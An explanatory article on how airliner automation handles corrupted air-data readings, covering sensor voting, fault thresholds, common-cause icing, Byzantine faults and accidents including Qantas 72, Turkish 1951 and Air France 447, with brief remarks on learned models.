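# Automation acting on corrupted sensor data in airliner accidents

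## How an airliner measures the air and what its automation does with the readings

Computers control an airliner for most of its flight, using measurements of the air outside. Small tubes, holes and vanes on the fuselage supply the raw signals, from which the aircraft's systems calculate airspeed, altitude, Mach number (speed as a fraction of the speed of sound) and angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engineers call these quantities air data. The readings are nearly always right, but on some flights they have been wrong, and the automation has either flown the aircraft on false values or disconnected and left the pilots to work out what was happening. Accident investigators have documented those flights in detail. Their findings also bear on learned models, a newer kind of software in which a function is fitted to data rather than written out as rules.

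These are the main flights, in order of date:

- Qantas 72, 7 October 2008, Airbus A330-303: nobody died, but the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), counted 119 injured.
- XL Airways Germany 888T, 27 November 2008, Airbus A320-232: all seven on board died, and the Flight Safety Foundation relates that ice had blocked the angle-of-attack sensors.
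- Turkish Airlines 1951, 25 February 2009, Boeing 737-800: nine people died, according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport* (2010).
- Air France 447, 1 June 2009, Airbus A330-203: all 228 on board died, and French investigators set out the causes in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).
- Lufthansa 1829, 5 November 2014, Airbus A321-231: nobody was hurt, according to German investigators in the BFU's *Interim Report* (2015).
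- Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018, Boeing 737 MAX 8: 189 people died.
- Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019, Boeing 737 MAX 8: 157 people died.
- JetBlue 1230, 30 October 2025, Airbus A320: nobody died, and AeroInside, in *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, relays the American investigators' count of 22 minor injuries.

### Airspeed, angle of attack and height

Airspeed comes from the difference between two pressures. A pitot probe is a tube that points forward into the airflow. The pressure inside it, total pressure, is the ordinary pressure of the surrounding air plus an extra amount due to the aircraft's motion. Static ports, small holes in the side of the fuselage, admit only the ordinary part. As the US Federal Aviation Administration explains in the FAA's *Flight Instruments*, subtracting static pressure from total pressure leaves the part that depends on speed. At low speeds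 the relation is

pₜ − pₛ = ½ρV²

where pₜ is total pressure, pₛ static pressure, ρ the density of the air and V the speed. Airliners fly fast enough to compress the air in front of them, so for Mach number M the standard formula uses a ratio: pₜ/pₛ = (1 + 0.2M²)^3.5. Altitude comes from static pressure alone, because air pressure falls with height.

The speed on the pilots' displays is roughly a measure of how hard the air presses on the aircraft, which is what matters for lift. It can be far lower than the aircraft's true speed through the air. In the BEA's example, an A330 at 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8 moves through the air at 461 knots while its displays show 272.

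A vane on the side of the nose measures angle of attack by turning to line up with the airflow, like a weathercock. Angle of attack is different from pitch, which is the angle of the fuselage to the horizon. An aircraft that is sinking fast can have its nose level and a very high angle of attack. A larger angle of attack gives more lift up to a critical angle, beyond which the flow over the wing breaks up and lift drops. This is a stall, and lowering the nose corrects it. A slower aircraft needs a larger angle to carry the same weight, so one that keeps losing speed in level flight will eventually stall.

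At high altitude, an airliner cruises at an angle of attack only slightly below the one that sets off its stall warning. The ATSB puts the A330's normal cruise angle at about 2 to 3 degrees, and the BEA's figures put the stall warning only about 1.5 degrees above the angle for cruise at Mach 0.8. Yet most airliners do not show angle of attack to their pilots, who have to infer it from speed.

Near the ground, an airliner also uses a radio altimeter, which sends a radio signal downwards and times the echo to measure the height above whatever lies beneath. The Dutch Safety Board notes that the 737-800's displays show this height from 2,500 feet down, and that automatic systems use it during the approach and landing.

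### From the vane to the elevator

The A330 has three angle-of-attack vanes, and each feeds its own air data inertial reference unit (ADIRU), a computer that turns raw sensor signals into flight data. (Pitot pressure first passes through a small module that converts it into a digital signal.) According to the ATSB, each vane sends two independent electrical signals. If the two agree, the ADIRU removes a fixed 25-degree offset, corrects for the position of the flaps and slats on the wing, and transmits the result 16 times a second to all three primary flight control computers.

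Those computers check the incoming values 25 times a second, compare the three sources, and derive a single figure to use, a process loosely called voting. One of the computers acts as master. If its figure for angle of attack exceeds a set limit, it sends an electrical signal to hydraulic actuators, which lower the nose by moving the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that pitch the aircraft. This arrangement, with no cable or rod joining the pilot's stick to the elevators, is called fly-by-wire.

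On Qantas 72, one ADIRU transmitted an angle of attack of 50.6 degrees when the true figure was about 2.3. The comparison stage should have stopped this false reading but did not, and the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down out of a possible 15. For about 1.8 seconds, the crew's stick inputs did not affect the aircraft's pitch. At least 60 passengers were sitting without their seat belts fastened.

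One bad measurement can also corrupt several outputs, because ADIRUs compute many quantities from few measurements. The BEA worked through the case of an A330 at 35,000 feet whose pitot probe ices up until the computed Mach number falls from 0.8 to 0.3. By the Mach formula above, that takes a loss of roughly 30 per cent of the total pressure. The displayed airspeed drops from 272 knots to 97. The displayed altitude falls by about 300 feet, because the ADIRU uses Mach number to correct its static pressure, and the computed outside air temperature rises by 23 degrees. The system calculates wind by comparing speed through the air with speed over the ground, so a real headwind of 30 knots becomes a false tailwind of 249 knots. A plausibility check, which tests whether a value is physically possible or fits other evidence, could catch a jump in wind that large.

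### What the automation does with the numbers

The autopilot steers the aircraft along a chosen path by sending commands to the flight controls. Autothrust, which Boeing calls the autothrottle, sets engine power, usually to hold a chosen speed. On Airbus fly-by-wire types, envelope protection operates at a lower level than both and limits what even a human pilot can make the aircraft do. According to the BEA, an A330 with working angle-of-attack protection will not stall even if the pilot holds the stick fully back.

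Which protections are available depends on the control law, the rule the flight computers use to turn stick movements into control-surface movements. Normal law includes all the protections, which guard against stalling, excessive speed, extreme pitch or bank, and overloading the structure. Alternate law, which takes over after certain failures or disagreements, drops some of them, including stall protection, which it replaces with a stall warning. Direct law drops them all and moves each surface in proportion to the stick.

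The Boeing 737 has older, mechanically linked controls and no comparable series of control laws. The 737 MAX added an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moves the stabilizer (the horizontal tail) to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack is high. MCAS has a different purpose from the Airbus protection, but in both systems a falsely high angle-of-attack reading produces a nose-down command.

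### How the readings go wrong

The effect of a sensor fault depends largely on whether the equipment detects it. Each value that an A330's ADIRU transmits carries a status code. If the unit detects a problem, it marks the value invalid and the receiving computers ignore it. The ATSB describes this self-detection as the main line of defence. Outright loss of a signal is therefore the mildest kind of fault, at least while other sources remain. Wrong values that carry a valid code are more dangerous. On Turkish 1951, the left radio altimeter gave a height of −8 feet and its own system classed the reading as good. Dekker (2023), who examined the human factors of the crash, found that the crew had no failure flag, light or warning about it.

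Unflagged errors take several forms. A bias is a constant offset, for example from a vane fitted a few degrees out of alignment. A bias within the tolerance of the comparison between sensors can last the whole flight, though on the A330 its effect would be very minor. Drift is an error that grows, and it affects the controls slightly before it is large enough for the computers to reject. Spikes are brief jumps to a wrong value and back, as happened on Qantas 72.

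A frozen sensor is harder to notice, because it keeps reporting a value that was once correct. If ice locks a vane during cruise, it keeps showing a normal cruise angle while the aircraft slows towards a stall. The FAA handbook explains that a pitot probe's error depends on which of its openings are blocked. If ice or dirt blocks the front opening but leaves the drain hole clear, pressure leaks out and the airspeed reading falls to zero. If both are blocked, the pressure stays trapped and the reading changes with altitude instead of speed. In a climb, the static pressure falls, so the difference between it and the trapped pressure grows and the instrument shows the aircraft speeding up. A pilot who believed that reading would be inclined to raise the nose.

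The faults described so far affect a single sensor, and a second or third sensor offers some defence against them. A common-cause failure removes that defence because it makes several sensors wrong at once. The A330's designers had recognised that two matching false angles of attack would lead the flight computers to reject the correct third one, but according to the ATSB, they judged a simultaneous failure of two air data units "extremely improbable". That judgement is fair if the failures are independent, since the chance of both is then the product of two small numbers. Icing failures are not independent, because ice reaches every probe on the fuselage at about the same time. On Air France 447, ice crystals probably entered the pitot tubes faster than the heaters could melt them. The BEA notes that such a blockage leaves no visible ice on the outside of the probe and usually clears within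 a minute or two.

Data can also be corrupted after leaving a healthy sensor, a problem that better or additional probes would not prevent. The vanes on Qantas 72 worked properly, but the ATSB concluded that the ADIRU's processor had probably sent out the value of an unrelated quantity labelled as angle of attack. Investigators knew of only three such failures in more than 128 million hours of operation. The JetBlue event of 2025 may be another case of corruption inside a computer. *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (Kammel and Philip, 2025) reported the manufacturer's warning that intense solar radiation could corrupt data on the A320 family. An early official notice, the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, relays an American account of a pitch-down lasting four to five seconds, likely during a switchover between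 flight control computers.

### Acting on false data and withdrawing from it

How the automation responds to a fault matters as much as the fault itself. On Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, the autothrottle took its height from the left radio altimeter, which wrongly read −8 feet. That reading met one condition for a mode meant for the last 27 feet of a landing. The other conditions happened to be met too, so the autothrottle cut the engines to idle. The autopilot was using the right-hand altimeter, which was correct, and it kept raising the nose to stay on the approach path as the aircraft slowed. By the time the stall warning came, at about 460 feet, the speed had dropped to 107 knots, well below the 144 knots the crew had selected.

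When the measured airspeeds on Air France 447 stopped agreeing, the autopilot disconnected instead of continuing to fly on false readings, and the flight controls changed from normal to alternate law. Two copilots suddenly had manual control at night, at high altitude, with unreliable speeds and without stall protection. They made inappropriate control inputs and did not recognise the stall that followed. The aircraft hit the water 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the speeds first went wrong.

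Withdrawal is often safe, since pilots can fly without an autopilot. A stricter check on the inputs makes the automation hand over to the crew in some cases where it would otherwise have acted on false data, but this does not remove the hazard, because the result then depends on what the crew can see and what they have practised. Both can happen on the same flight. On Qantas 72, the computers acted on false angle-of-attack readings twice and switched to alternate law only during the second pitch-down.

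### Learned models and their inputs

All the functions described so far follow rules that engineers wrote. A patient reader can work out from the logic what an A330 will do with an angle of attack reading of 50.6 degrees. This doesn't guarantee that flaws will be noticed, and Airbus engineers missed one in that logic for years. Once they looked for it, they found it and could identify exactly which sequence of values would trigger it.

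A learned model contains much less logic that an engineer can read. A neural network, the most familiar kind, is a long chain of weighted sums and simple non-linear steps. It may have millions of weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs match a large set of examples. Nobody writes a line of code to handle high angles of attack. Engineers learn how the model behaves mainly by testing it, and good results on data resembling the training examples are little evidence of how it will handle different data. The network still returns an answer for any numbers it receives. Healthy instruments over flat ground near sea level would never produce a radio height of −8 feet together with a pressure altitude of 2,000 feet, but the network would compute a command from those readings as it would from any others.

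One response is out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike those in the training data. It works fairly well for the −8 feet case. A frozen vane is harder to detect because a steady 3 degrees is about the most common reading on an airliner. The reading is wrong only in relation to the aircraft's speed, weight and path through the air, so a detector that ignores those relations won't flag it.

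## Comparing redundant sensors: what voting can and cannot catch

A computer with one sensor has nothing to check a reading against, so airliners carry two or three of most air data sensors and compare their readings. With two, a large difference shows that at least one reading is wrong, but not which. If one angle-of-attack vane reads 2 degrees and the other 12, the aircraft could be cruising normally or be close to a stall. Averaging the two gives 7 degrees, which is wrong in either case.

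Two sources are enough where the system can safely stop, but a function that has to keep working in flight needs a third. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives the example of the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, which two separately written programs control. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a preset delay, and the crew can still fly and land using backup procedures. Swedish State Railways applied the same idea to signalling around Gothenburg, where a disagreement between two programs turned the signals red.

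With three readings, a computer can take the median, the middle value. If two healthy sensors read a and b, with a no larger than b, and the third gives an arbitrary value x, the median is a when x is below a, b when x is above b, and x when it lies between them. The median therefore always stays within the range of the two healthy readings. For readings of 2.2, 2.4 and 50.6 degrees, the median is 2.4 and the average is 18.4.

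This guarantee holds only if at most one sensor is wrong and every computer taking the median receives the same three readings. The first condition failed on XL Airways 888T and Lufthansa 1829, where two vanes froze at similar angles and the working vane's reading was the outlier.

### Deciding when to reject a reading

Taking the median protects against one bad sensor without identifying it. Engineers still want to identify it, because if it stays in the vote, a second failure can make the result wrong. The usual test compares each sensor's reading with the others and rejects a sensor if the difference stays above a monitoring threshold for longer than a confirmation time.

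Both settings are necessary because healthy sensors disagree too. Vanes on opposite sides of the nose read differently when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, and computers sample them at slightly different moments. Suppose each vane has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.3 degrees. The difference between two vanes has a standard deviation of 0.42 degrees. A threshold of 1 degree would cause a false alarm on about 1.8 per cent of comparisons, or roughly once every two seconds at 25 comparisons a second. Raising the threshold to 2.5 degrees cuts false alarms to about one in 3,000 hours, but a vane could then be 2 degrees out for the whole flight undetected.

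The alternative is to keep the 1-degree threshold and wait until 25 comparisons in a row exceed it. False alarms would almost disappear if the errors were independent from one moment to the next, but disagreements often last because a gust or a sideslip can hold two vanes apart for seconds. False alarms would therefore be more common than that calculation predicts. Waiting also gives the automation another second in which to act on a false value.

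A rate limit reduces the harm during the confirmation time by restricting how fast the accepted value can change. With a limit of 2 degrees per second and a confirmation time of one second, a sudden jump to 50.6 degrees moves the accepted value by only 2 degrees before the computer rejects the source. However, the limit also delays a real jump caused by a gust or a sharp pull-up, when stall protection most needs the current value.

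Latching keeps a rejected source out for the rest of the flight, even if its readings return to normal. This guards against intermittent faults, which can otherwise go undetected between checks. The ATSB found that the A330's angle-of-attack algorithm could not handle spikes 1.2 seconds apart from a single unit. But latching also excludes a sensor that has recovered, such as a pitot probe whose ice has melted, and leaves the computers with two sources or fewer.

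Every setting involves this trade-off. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on certifying aircraft systems, the FAA asks manufacturers to make the detection of real failures as likely as possible and false detection as unlikely as possible, but gives no figures for either. Manufacturers are also under pressure to tighten the settings. According to *Airbus Efforts Towards Advanced Fault Diagnosis for Flight Control System Actuators*, newer designs have to detect smaller faults in less time because some control faults can affect the loads on the structure.

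False rejection shut down all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 as it landed at Taipei Songshan on 14 June 2020. Each computer has a command channel and a monitoring channel, which calculate the same orders and compare them. Aviation Safety Network relays the Taiwanese investigators' finding that the first computer's two channels were well out of sync at touchdown. The pilot was moving the rudder pedals just as the control law changed for the ground, and the channels' rudder orders differed by more than the threshold, so the computer shut down. The second and third computers took over in turn, were similarly out of sync, and shut down too. The aircraft then lost its thrust reversers, ground spoilers and automatic brakes. The crew braked manually and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway, with all 87 people on board safe.

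### Failures with a shared cause

Voting is at its best when sensors fail one at a time. Take three sensors that each have a 0.0001 chance of failing in a given hour, a figure chosen for illustration. Three different pairs could fail, so if the failures are independent, the chance of losing two in the same hour is about

3 × 0.0001² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

or 3 in 100 million. Now suppose that 5 per cent of each sensor's failures come from something that disables all three, such as icing or a repeated maintenance error. The chance of that happening in the same hour is

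0.05 × 0.0001 = 5 × 10⁻⁶

or 5 in a million. This is about 170 times the independent figure, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all the risk.

Adding more sensors of the same kind barely changes the total risk of a wrong median. With five sensors, the median is wrong only if at least three of them are. The chance of three failing independently is about 1 in 100 billion, but the shared cause still adds a risk of 5 in a million. With three sensors, the two risks would be equal only if the shared cause accounted for 0.03 per cent of failures instead of 5 per cent.

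A fixed percentage is also a simplification. For pitot probes, the shared part may be negligible in clear air and close to 100 per cent in a cloud of ice crystals, so an average over all flying hours does not show the few hours when the vote is nearly useless.

### The one-in-a-billion target

FAA certification guidance classifies failure conditions by the severity of their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

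| Severity | Effect | Highest probability per flight hour, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significant loss of margin, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

The last figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s. Officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the aircraft's systems, so they set a limit of 1 in 10 million for all system causes combined. Adding up every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 1 in a billion. The FAA has kept the number because it considers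 the resulting safety record acceptable.

Service experience can hardly confirm that a design meets such a target. The A330 and A340 fleets had flown more than 28 million hours by the time of the ATSB report. At a rate of one event per billion hours, one would expect about 0.028 events in that time, and at ten times that rate, only 0.28. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on analysis, much of which assumes that failures are independent and multiplies their probabilities.

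A separate rule partly makes up for this weakness. Under it, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer calculates that failure to be. The guidance exempts only failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, and manufacturers can't use probability calculations to justify the exemption. The guidance also counts as a single failure "any set of failures that cannot be shown to be independent". On a strict reading, ice that blocks all the pitot probes is one failure, so the 5 per cent calculation is irrelevant. The rule still depends on somebody recognising the connection, and the guidance calls for specific studies of shared locations, outside events and common design errors.

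Hidden failures also make it more likely that two sensors will be out of action at once, because one that failed unnoticed last week is still out when the next one fails. At 0.0001 failures per hour, a sensor that nobody checks for 1,000 hours has a nearly 10 per cent chance of having failed by the end. One method the guidance accepts is to keep the failure rate multiplied by the hidden time below 1 in 1,000, which for this sensor means finding the fault within 10 hours. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a rule in force since 26 September 2024, requires manufacturers to limit catastrophic combinations of two failures where either could stay hidden for more than one flight. Before then, American regulations did not rule out certifying an aircraft with such a combination. European regulators adopted comparable criteria in 2020.

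The assessment treats pilots much more crudely. The FAA considers it not currently feasible to estimate crew error numerically. If specialists judge that a crew will recognise a failure and can handle it without excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the crew responds correctly. If that judgement is wrong, the analysis can be far off even when the sensor failure rates are precise.

### Independently written programs

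Design errors can also cause redundant units to fail together. Three identical computers running the same program make the same mistake on the same input, however far apart they are in the aircraft. One proposed remedy is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs to the same specification and the system votes on the outputs. This works as hoped only if the teams make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson tested whether they do in a large experiment.

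Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs, each meant to decide from radar data whether a simplified anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. The students could not discuss the task with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. The researchers ran all 27 on another million cases and checked the answers against a separate program that had already been through several million tests.

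The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently at their observed rates, at least two would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The difference was about 100 standard deviations, so the researchers rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent.

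The common faults they analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so similar training at one university does not explain those faults. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Of two programs with this fault, one failed on 231 inputs, including all 37 on which the other failed.

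Voting would still have helped. The published counts imply that if three of these programs were picked at random for a two-out-of-three vote, at least two would fail together on about 37 inputs per million, on average. A single program would fail on about 700, so voting would have cut failures 19-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one input per million. A safety case that assumed independence would have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of more than 30.

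The programmers were students, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and they all addressed the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. They also noted that their most experienced real-time programmer made several of the common mistakes. A later study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that hardware is different because parts that physically wear out can fail independently, which gives no assurance that design errors will be independent.

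The question is current again because language models have made it easy to produce extra programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. Ensembles of models trained on the same data raise a similar doubt about independence.

### One source, different readings

The median also requires every computer to receive the same readings, and a sensor or link on the edge of failure can prevent that. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease point out that even computers connected to the same wire can get different values, because one may interpret a weak signal as a 0 and another as a 1. Engineers call such faults Byzantine, after the paper's story of generals, some of them traitors, who surround a city and communicate only by messenger.

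Three participants cannot guarantee agreement if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a commander sends orders to two lieutenants, and the first is told to attack but hears from the second that the order was to retreat. Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant can't tell which. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who was told to retreat has to retreat. If the commander is the traitor, the two loyal lieutenants therefore do opposite things. Lamport and his colleagues show that tolerating f traitors takes at least 3f + 1 participants, so tolerating one takes at least four. This limit does not apply if messages carry signatures that nobody can forge.

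With four participants, the solution is for each lieutenant to pass the commander's order on to the others and then take the majority or the median. In an aircraft, the sensor corresponds to the commander and the computers to the lieutenants. Suppose a faulty sensor sends 2, 9 and 50 degrees to three computers. After they exchange what they received, all three have the same list and choose the median, 9. The computers agree, but the value may be meaningless, so the aircraft still needs redundant sensors. With the exchange, each reading takes nine messages instead of three.

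The paper also describes how the problem can arise without a faulty part, when two computers sample a changing value at slightly different moments and get different numbers. Something very similar happened at Taipei, where the two channels were out of step while the pilot moved the pedals. Daniels (2022), in *What do Byzantine Generals and Airbus Airliners Have in Common?*, argues that the 1982 solution would have avoided the incident. Driscoll (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, expected the official fixes to make a repeat much less likely but not to solve the underlying problem.

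Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, also explains why full protection against Byzantine faults is rare. The Boeing 777's cockpit system has it, but the aircraft's flight controls have only a partial mechanism, because their designers discovered the problem late and the data network had too little spare capacity for a full exchange. RVS, a website on system safety, summarises a 2003 paper by Driscoll and three colleagues about a series of incidents involving such faults that almost grounded a fly-by-wire airliner type.

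Separate systems can also fail to agree. *Another instance of the Byzantine Generals problem?* (Daniels, 2023) discusses an Airbus A320 on which each engine's controller communicated with a different landing-gear computer. When the crew abandoned a landing, the thrust reverser on one engine stayed deployed. The aircraft veered left and became airborne just before the edge of the runway, and the crew later landed on one engine (Daniels, 2024, *Byzantine Generals Attack an Airbus A320*).

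### Checking a sensor against physics

Comparing sensors of the same kind cannot catch a group of them that are wrong and agree. A calculation from other measurements can, and engineers call this analytic redundancy. For angle of attack, the calculation can start from lift:

L = ½ρV²S × k(α − α₀)

Here ρ is air density, V true airspeed, S wing area and α angle of attack. The constant α₀ is the angle at which the wing gives no lift, and k is the gain in lift coefficient per degree, which is roughly constant below the stall. Lift must equal the aircraft's weight mg multiplied by the load factor n, which accelerometers measure and which is 1 in steady level flight. Rearranging gives an estimate of the angle without using a vane:

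α(estimated) = α₀ + 2nmg / (ρV²Sk)

The residual is the difference between the vane's reading and this estimate. It should stay near zero, and a residual test raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold for long enough.

As an illustration, a 200-tonne airliner might have a wing area of 360 square metres, k of 0.1 per degree and α₀ of −2.8 degrees. At 35,000 feet, the air density is about 0.38 kilograms per cubic metre. At 237 metres per second, close to Mach 0.8, the estimated angle is 2.3 degrees. A vane reading of 2.3 degrees gives a residual of zero, while a reading of 50.6 degrees gives a residual of more than 48 degrees, which exceeds any reasonable threshold.

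If the vane freezes at 2.3 degrees while the aircraft slows to 200 metres per second at the same height, the estimate rises to 4.4 degrees and the residual is −2.1 degrees. If all three vanes froze at that angle, each would show this residual, but comparing them with one another would reveal no fault.

But the threshold can't be very tight. In this example, a 3 per cent error in the aircraft's mass shifts the estimate by about 0.15 degrees, and a 3 per cent error in speed shifts it by about 0.3. Turbulence that briefly changes lift by 10 per cent adds 0.5 if the accelerometer data arrive late. A threshold of 1.5 degrees would leave some room for all of these, but the test would then miss the frozen vane until the aircraft had slowed to about 208 metres per second. An error of 1.5 degrees is also about as large as the A330's whole margin between cruise and stall warning at Mach 0.8.

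The estimate is only as accurate as the other measurements. If ice in the pitot probes makes the computed Mach number fall from 0.8 to 0.3, the estimated angle jumps above 30 degrees, and every healthy vane fails the test. Like a disagreement between two sensors, a large residual shows that something in the equation is wrong but not what. Three vanes that agree and respond normally to changes in flight would suggest that the airspeed is wrong, so the test works best alongside voting.

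Airbus has tried similar model-based checks on its flight controls. *Turning theory to practice in model-based FDI* describes a method that estimates a system parameter during operation and applies a decision test to detect and confirm faults. The method had reached validation trials at Airbus, and the paper presents it as a support for conventional monitoring. A 2016 talk at the engineering conference SYSTOL proposed using values calculated from physical models or from data as virtual sensors, so that more functions could stay available and pilots would have less to do. A virtual angle of attack that depends on airspeed would still be lost if the pitot probes failed.

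## Air France 447: iced pitot probes and automation that withdrew

Air France 447, an A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic at night, in the belt of storms near the equator. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested. The airspeed readings from all three pitot probes began to fall within about four seconds of one another. Voting among three sensors works only if at least two are accurate, and for parts of the next minute fewer than two were.

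### How ice blocks a heated probe

Each pitot probe has an electric heater that runs throughout the flight under the control of its own computer. The BEA found no malfunction in those computers.

Designers of probe heaters have traditionally worried about supercooled water, which stays liquid below its freezing point and turns to ice when it hits a cold surface. Ice crystals are already solid, so they bounce off the outside of the probe, but some enter the opening. Normally the heater melts them and the water runs out through drain holes. If crystals arrive faster than the heater and drains can clear them, they build up and block the tube. The pressure behind the blockage then drops from total towards static pressure, and the airspeed reading falls towards zero.

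The heater keeps melting the ice, so a probe stays blocked only while enough new crystals arrive to replace it. An A330 in cruise covers nearly eight nautical miles a minute and soon leaves the densest part of a cloud. That fits the BEA's figure of one or two minutes for a usual blockage, though one earlier event lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds. On Air France 447, the left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. The copilot in the left seat unintentionally prolonged the right-hand error by switching that display to another air data unit just before its own recovered.

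The probes exceeded the certification requirements, which covered only supercooled water, up to 30,000 feet and down to −40 °C. From 1995, Airbus set its own stricter requirements, with 26 test points. Some used ice crystals, which the company assumed to be 1 millimetre across. But scientists knew little about the real size and density of crystals at cruising altitude, and no wind tunnel could reproduce every condition a crew might meet. Most of the earlier airspeed failures in cruise had happened outside the conditions covered by the certification rules.

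### The airspeed vote

Each of the A330's three air data units calculates an airspeed from its own probe. The primary flight control computers combine the three as follows:

1. In normal operation, they use the median.
2. If one speed differs too much from the other two, they reject it and use the average of the remaining two.
3. If those two then differ too much from each other, they reject both and change to alternate 2 law, which has no stall protection.
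4. They also change to alternate 2 law if the voted speed falls by more than 30 knots in one second.

The 30-knot rule covers a case that the comparisons get wrong. Suppose all three speeds are 275 knots and two probes ice up together, so that the readings become 275, 120 and 115. The median is now 120, so the comparisons alone would reject the healthy probe's reading and average the other two, giving 117.5 knots. But the voted speed has just dropped by 155 knots, and no airliner can slow that much in a second. At that height, even a 30-knot drop in one second would require a deceleration of more than 2 g. According to the BEA, this plausibility check is meant to detect the blockage of several probes.

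On Air France 447, the speed reading from the copilot's probe fell first. The reading from the captain's probe fell almost immediately afterward, for less than a second. That brief overlap disconnected the autopilot and switched the control law to alternate. Two seconds later the standby probe's reading fell too, and the aircraft lost its autothrust and flight director bars. The control law stayed in alternate for the rest of the flight, even after the speed readings recovered. The Flight Safety Foundation says the system was "reacting as designed".

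The rule could still miss a gradual fall in measured airspeed. If the readings from two probes fell together at 10 knots per second, they would outvote the third without triggering the rule. The BEA studied 13 earlier airspeed failures on A330s and A340s. In two of them, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two airspeed readings agreed but were both wrong. In another two, the autothrust never disconnected, and engine fan speed swung between 48 and 100 per cent.

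Automation that stays engaged on false data can be worse than automation that withdraws. In 1996, a blocked probe on a Birgenair Boeing 757 made the captain's airspeed indicator read 350 knots during the climb. The autopilot raised the nose and the autothrottle reduced power, which would have been correct if the aircraft had been flying too fast, but it was losing speed and crashed into the sea.

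After its automation disconnected, Air France 447 could have flown on by itself for a while. In a BEA simulation without pilot input, the A330 gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. On the actual flight, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. It passed the limits of controlled flight less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected.

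### Would a check on wind have exposed the fault?

In the BEA's example of a false tailwind, the wrong Mach number first distorts the outside air temperature. An air data unit measures total temperature, the temperature of air that has come to rest against a probe, and uses Mach number M to work out the temperature of the undisturbed air:

T(static) = T(total) / (1 + 0.2M²)

Both temperatures are in kelvins. The static temperature gives the speed of sound, and multiplying that by the Mach number gives true airspeed. Ground speed, the other input to the wind calculation, stays correct because the inertial unit calculates it from motion sensors without using air pressure.

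| Quantity | Correct value, Mach 0.8 | Value when Mach reads 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed on the displays | 272 knots | 97 knots |
| Outside air temperature | −54 °C | −31 °C |
| Speed of sound | 576 knots | 607 knots |
| True airspeed | 461 knots | 182 knots |
| Speed over the ground | 431 knots | 431 knots |
| Wind | 30-knot headwind | 249-knot tailwind |

A jump of 279 knots within seconds would fail any sensible check on wind, and the false warming is a second clue. Recorded temperatures also rose by 10 to 20 degrees in nearly all of the earlier events.

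On Air France 447, the flight control computers detected the fault within about a second, but the crew saw only the consequences. The central warning display showed that the autopilot, the autothrust and the protections had been lost, but no message indicated that the airspeeds disagreed. One message gave a maximum speed and no minimum, which could have suggested that flying too fast was the main danger.

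A wind check would have been more useful in the two events where the autopilot re-engaged with matching false speeds. The lowest speeds recorded in the 13 events were below 100 knots. If two probes both give a speed that low in cruise, the implied wind is well over 200 knots, and a computer could block the autopilot from engaging. The check would still miss small errors, because a reading five knots too low looks like a wind change of about eight knots, which is ordinary near a storm.

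The same arithmetic can supply a substitute speed. A computer that keeps the last wind value from before the fault can add a 30-knot headwind to a ground speed of 431 knots and get the correct true airspeed of 461 knots. The BEA's investigators did something similar to work out when the stall warning should have sounded. They calculated Mach number from ground speed, wind and temperature, and the result matched the recorded Mach number well. An aircraft doing this in flight would have to assume that the wind stayed the same. If the wind along its path changed by 20 knots, the estimate would be off by about 13 knots on the pilots' airspeed scale. That is tolerable for a minute or so, and far better than a reading of 97 knots. Backup speed scales on some airliners avoid the problem by using other measurements.

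### The flight director bars that came back

The flight director is a pair of green bars in the middle of each pilot's main display. They show how to pitch and bank the aircraft to follow the selected path. The two computers that produce the bars also run the autopilot and autothrust, and need valid data from at least two air data units and two inertial units.

When no two data sources agreed, the flight director's bars vanished, but the flight director remained switched on and its button stayed lit. The bars reappeared by themselves once two sources had agreed again for about a second. The autopilot and autothrust, by contrast, stayed off after a fault until a pilot pressed a button.

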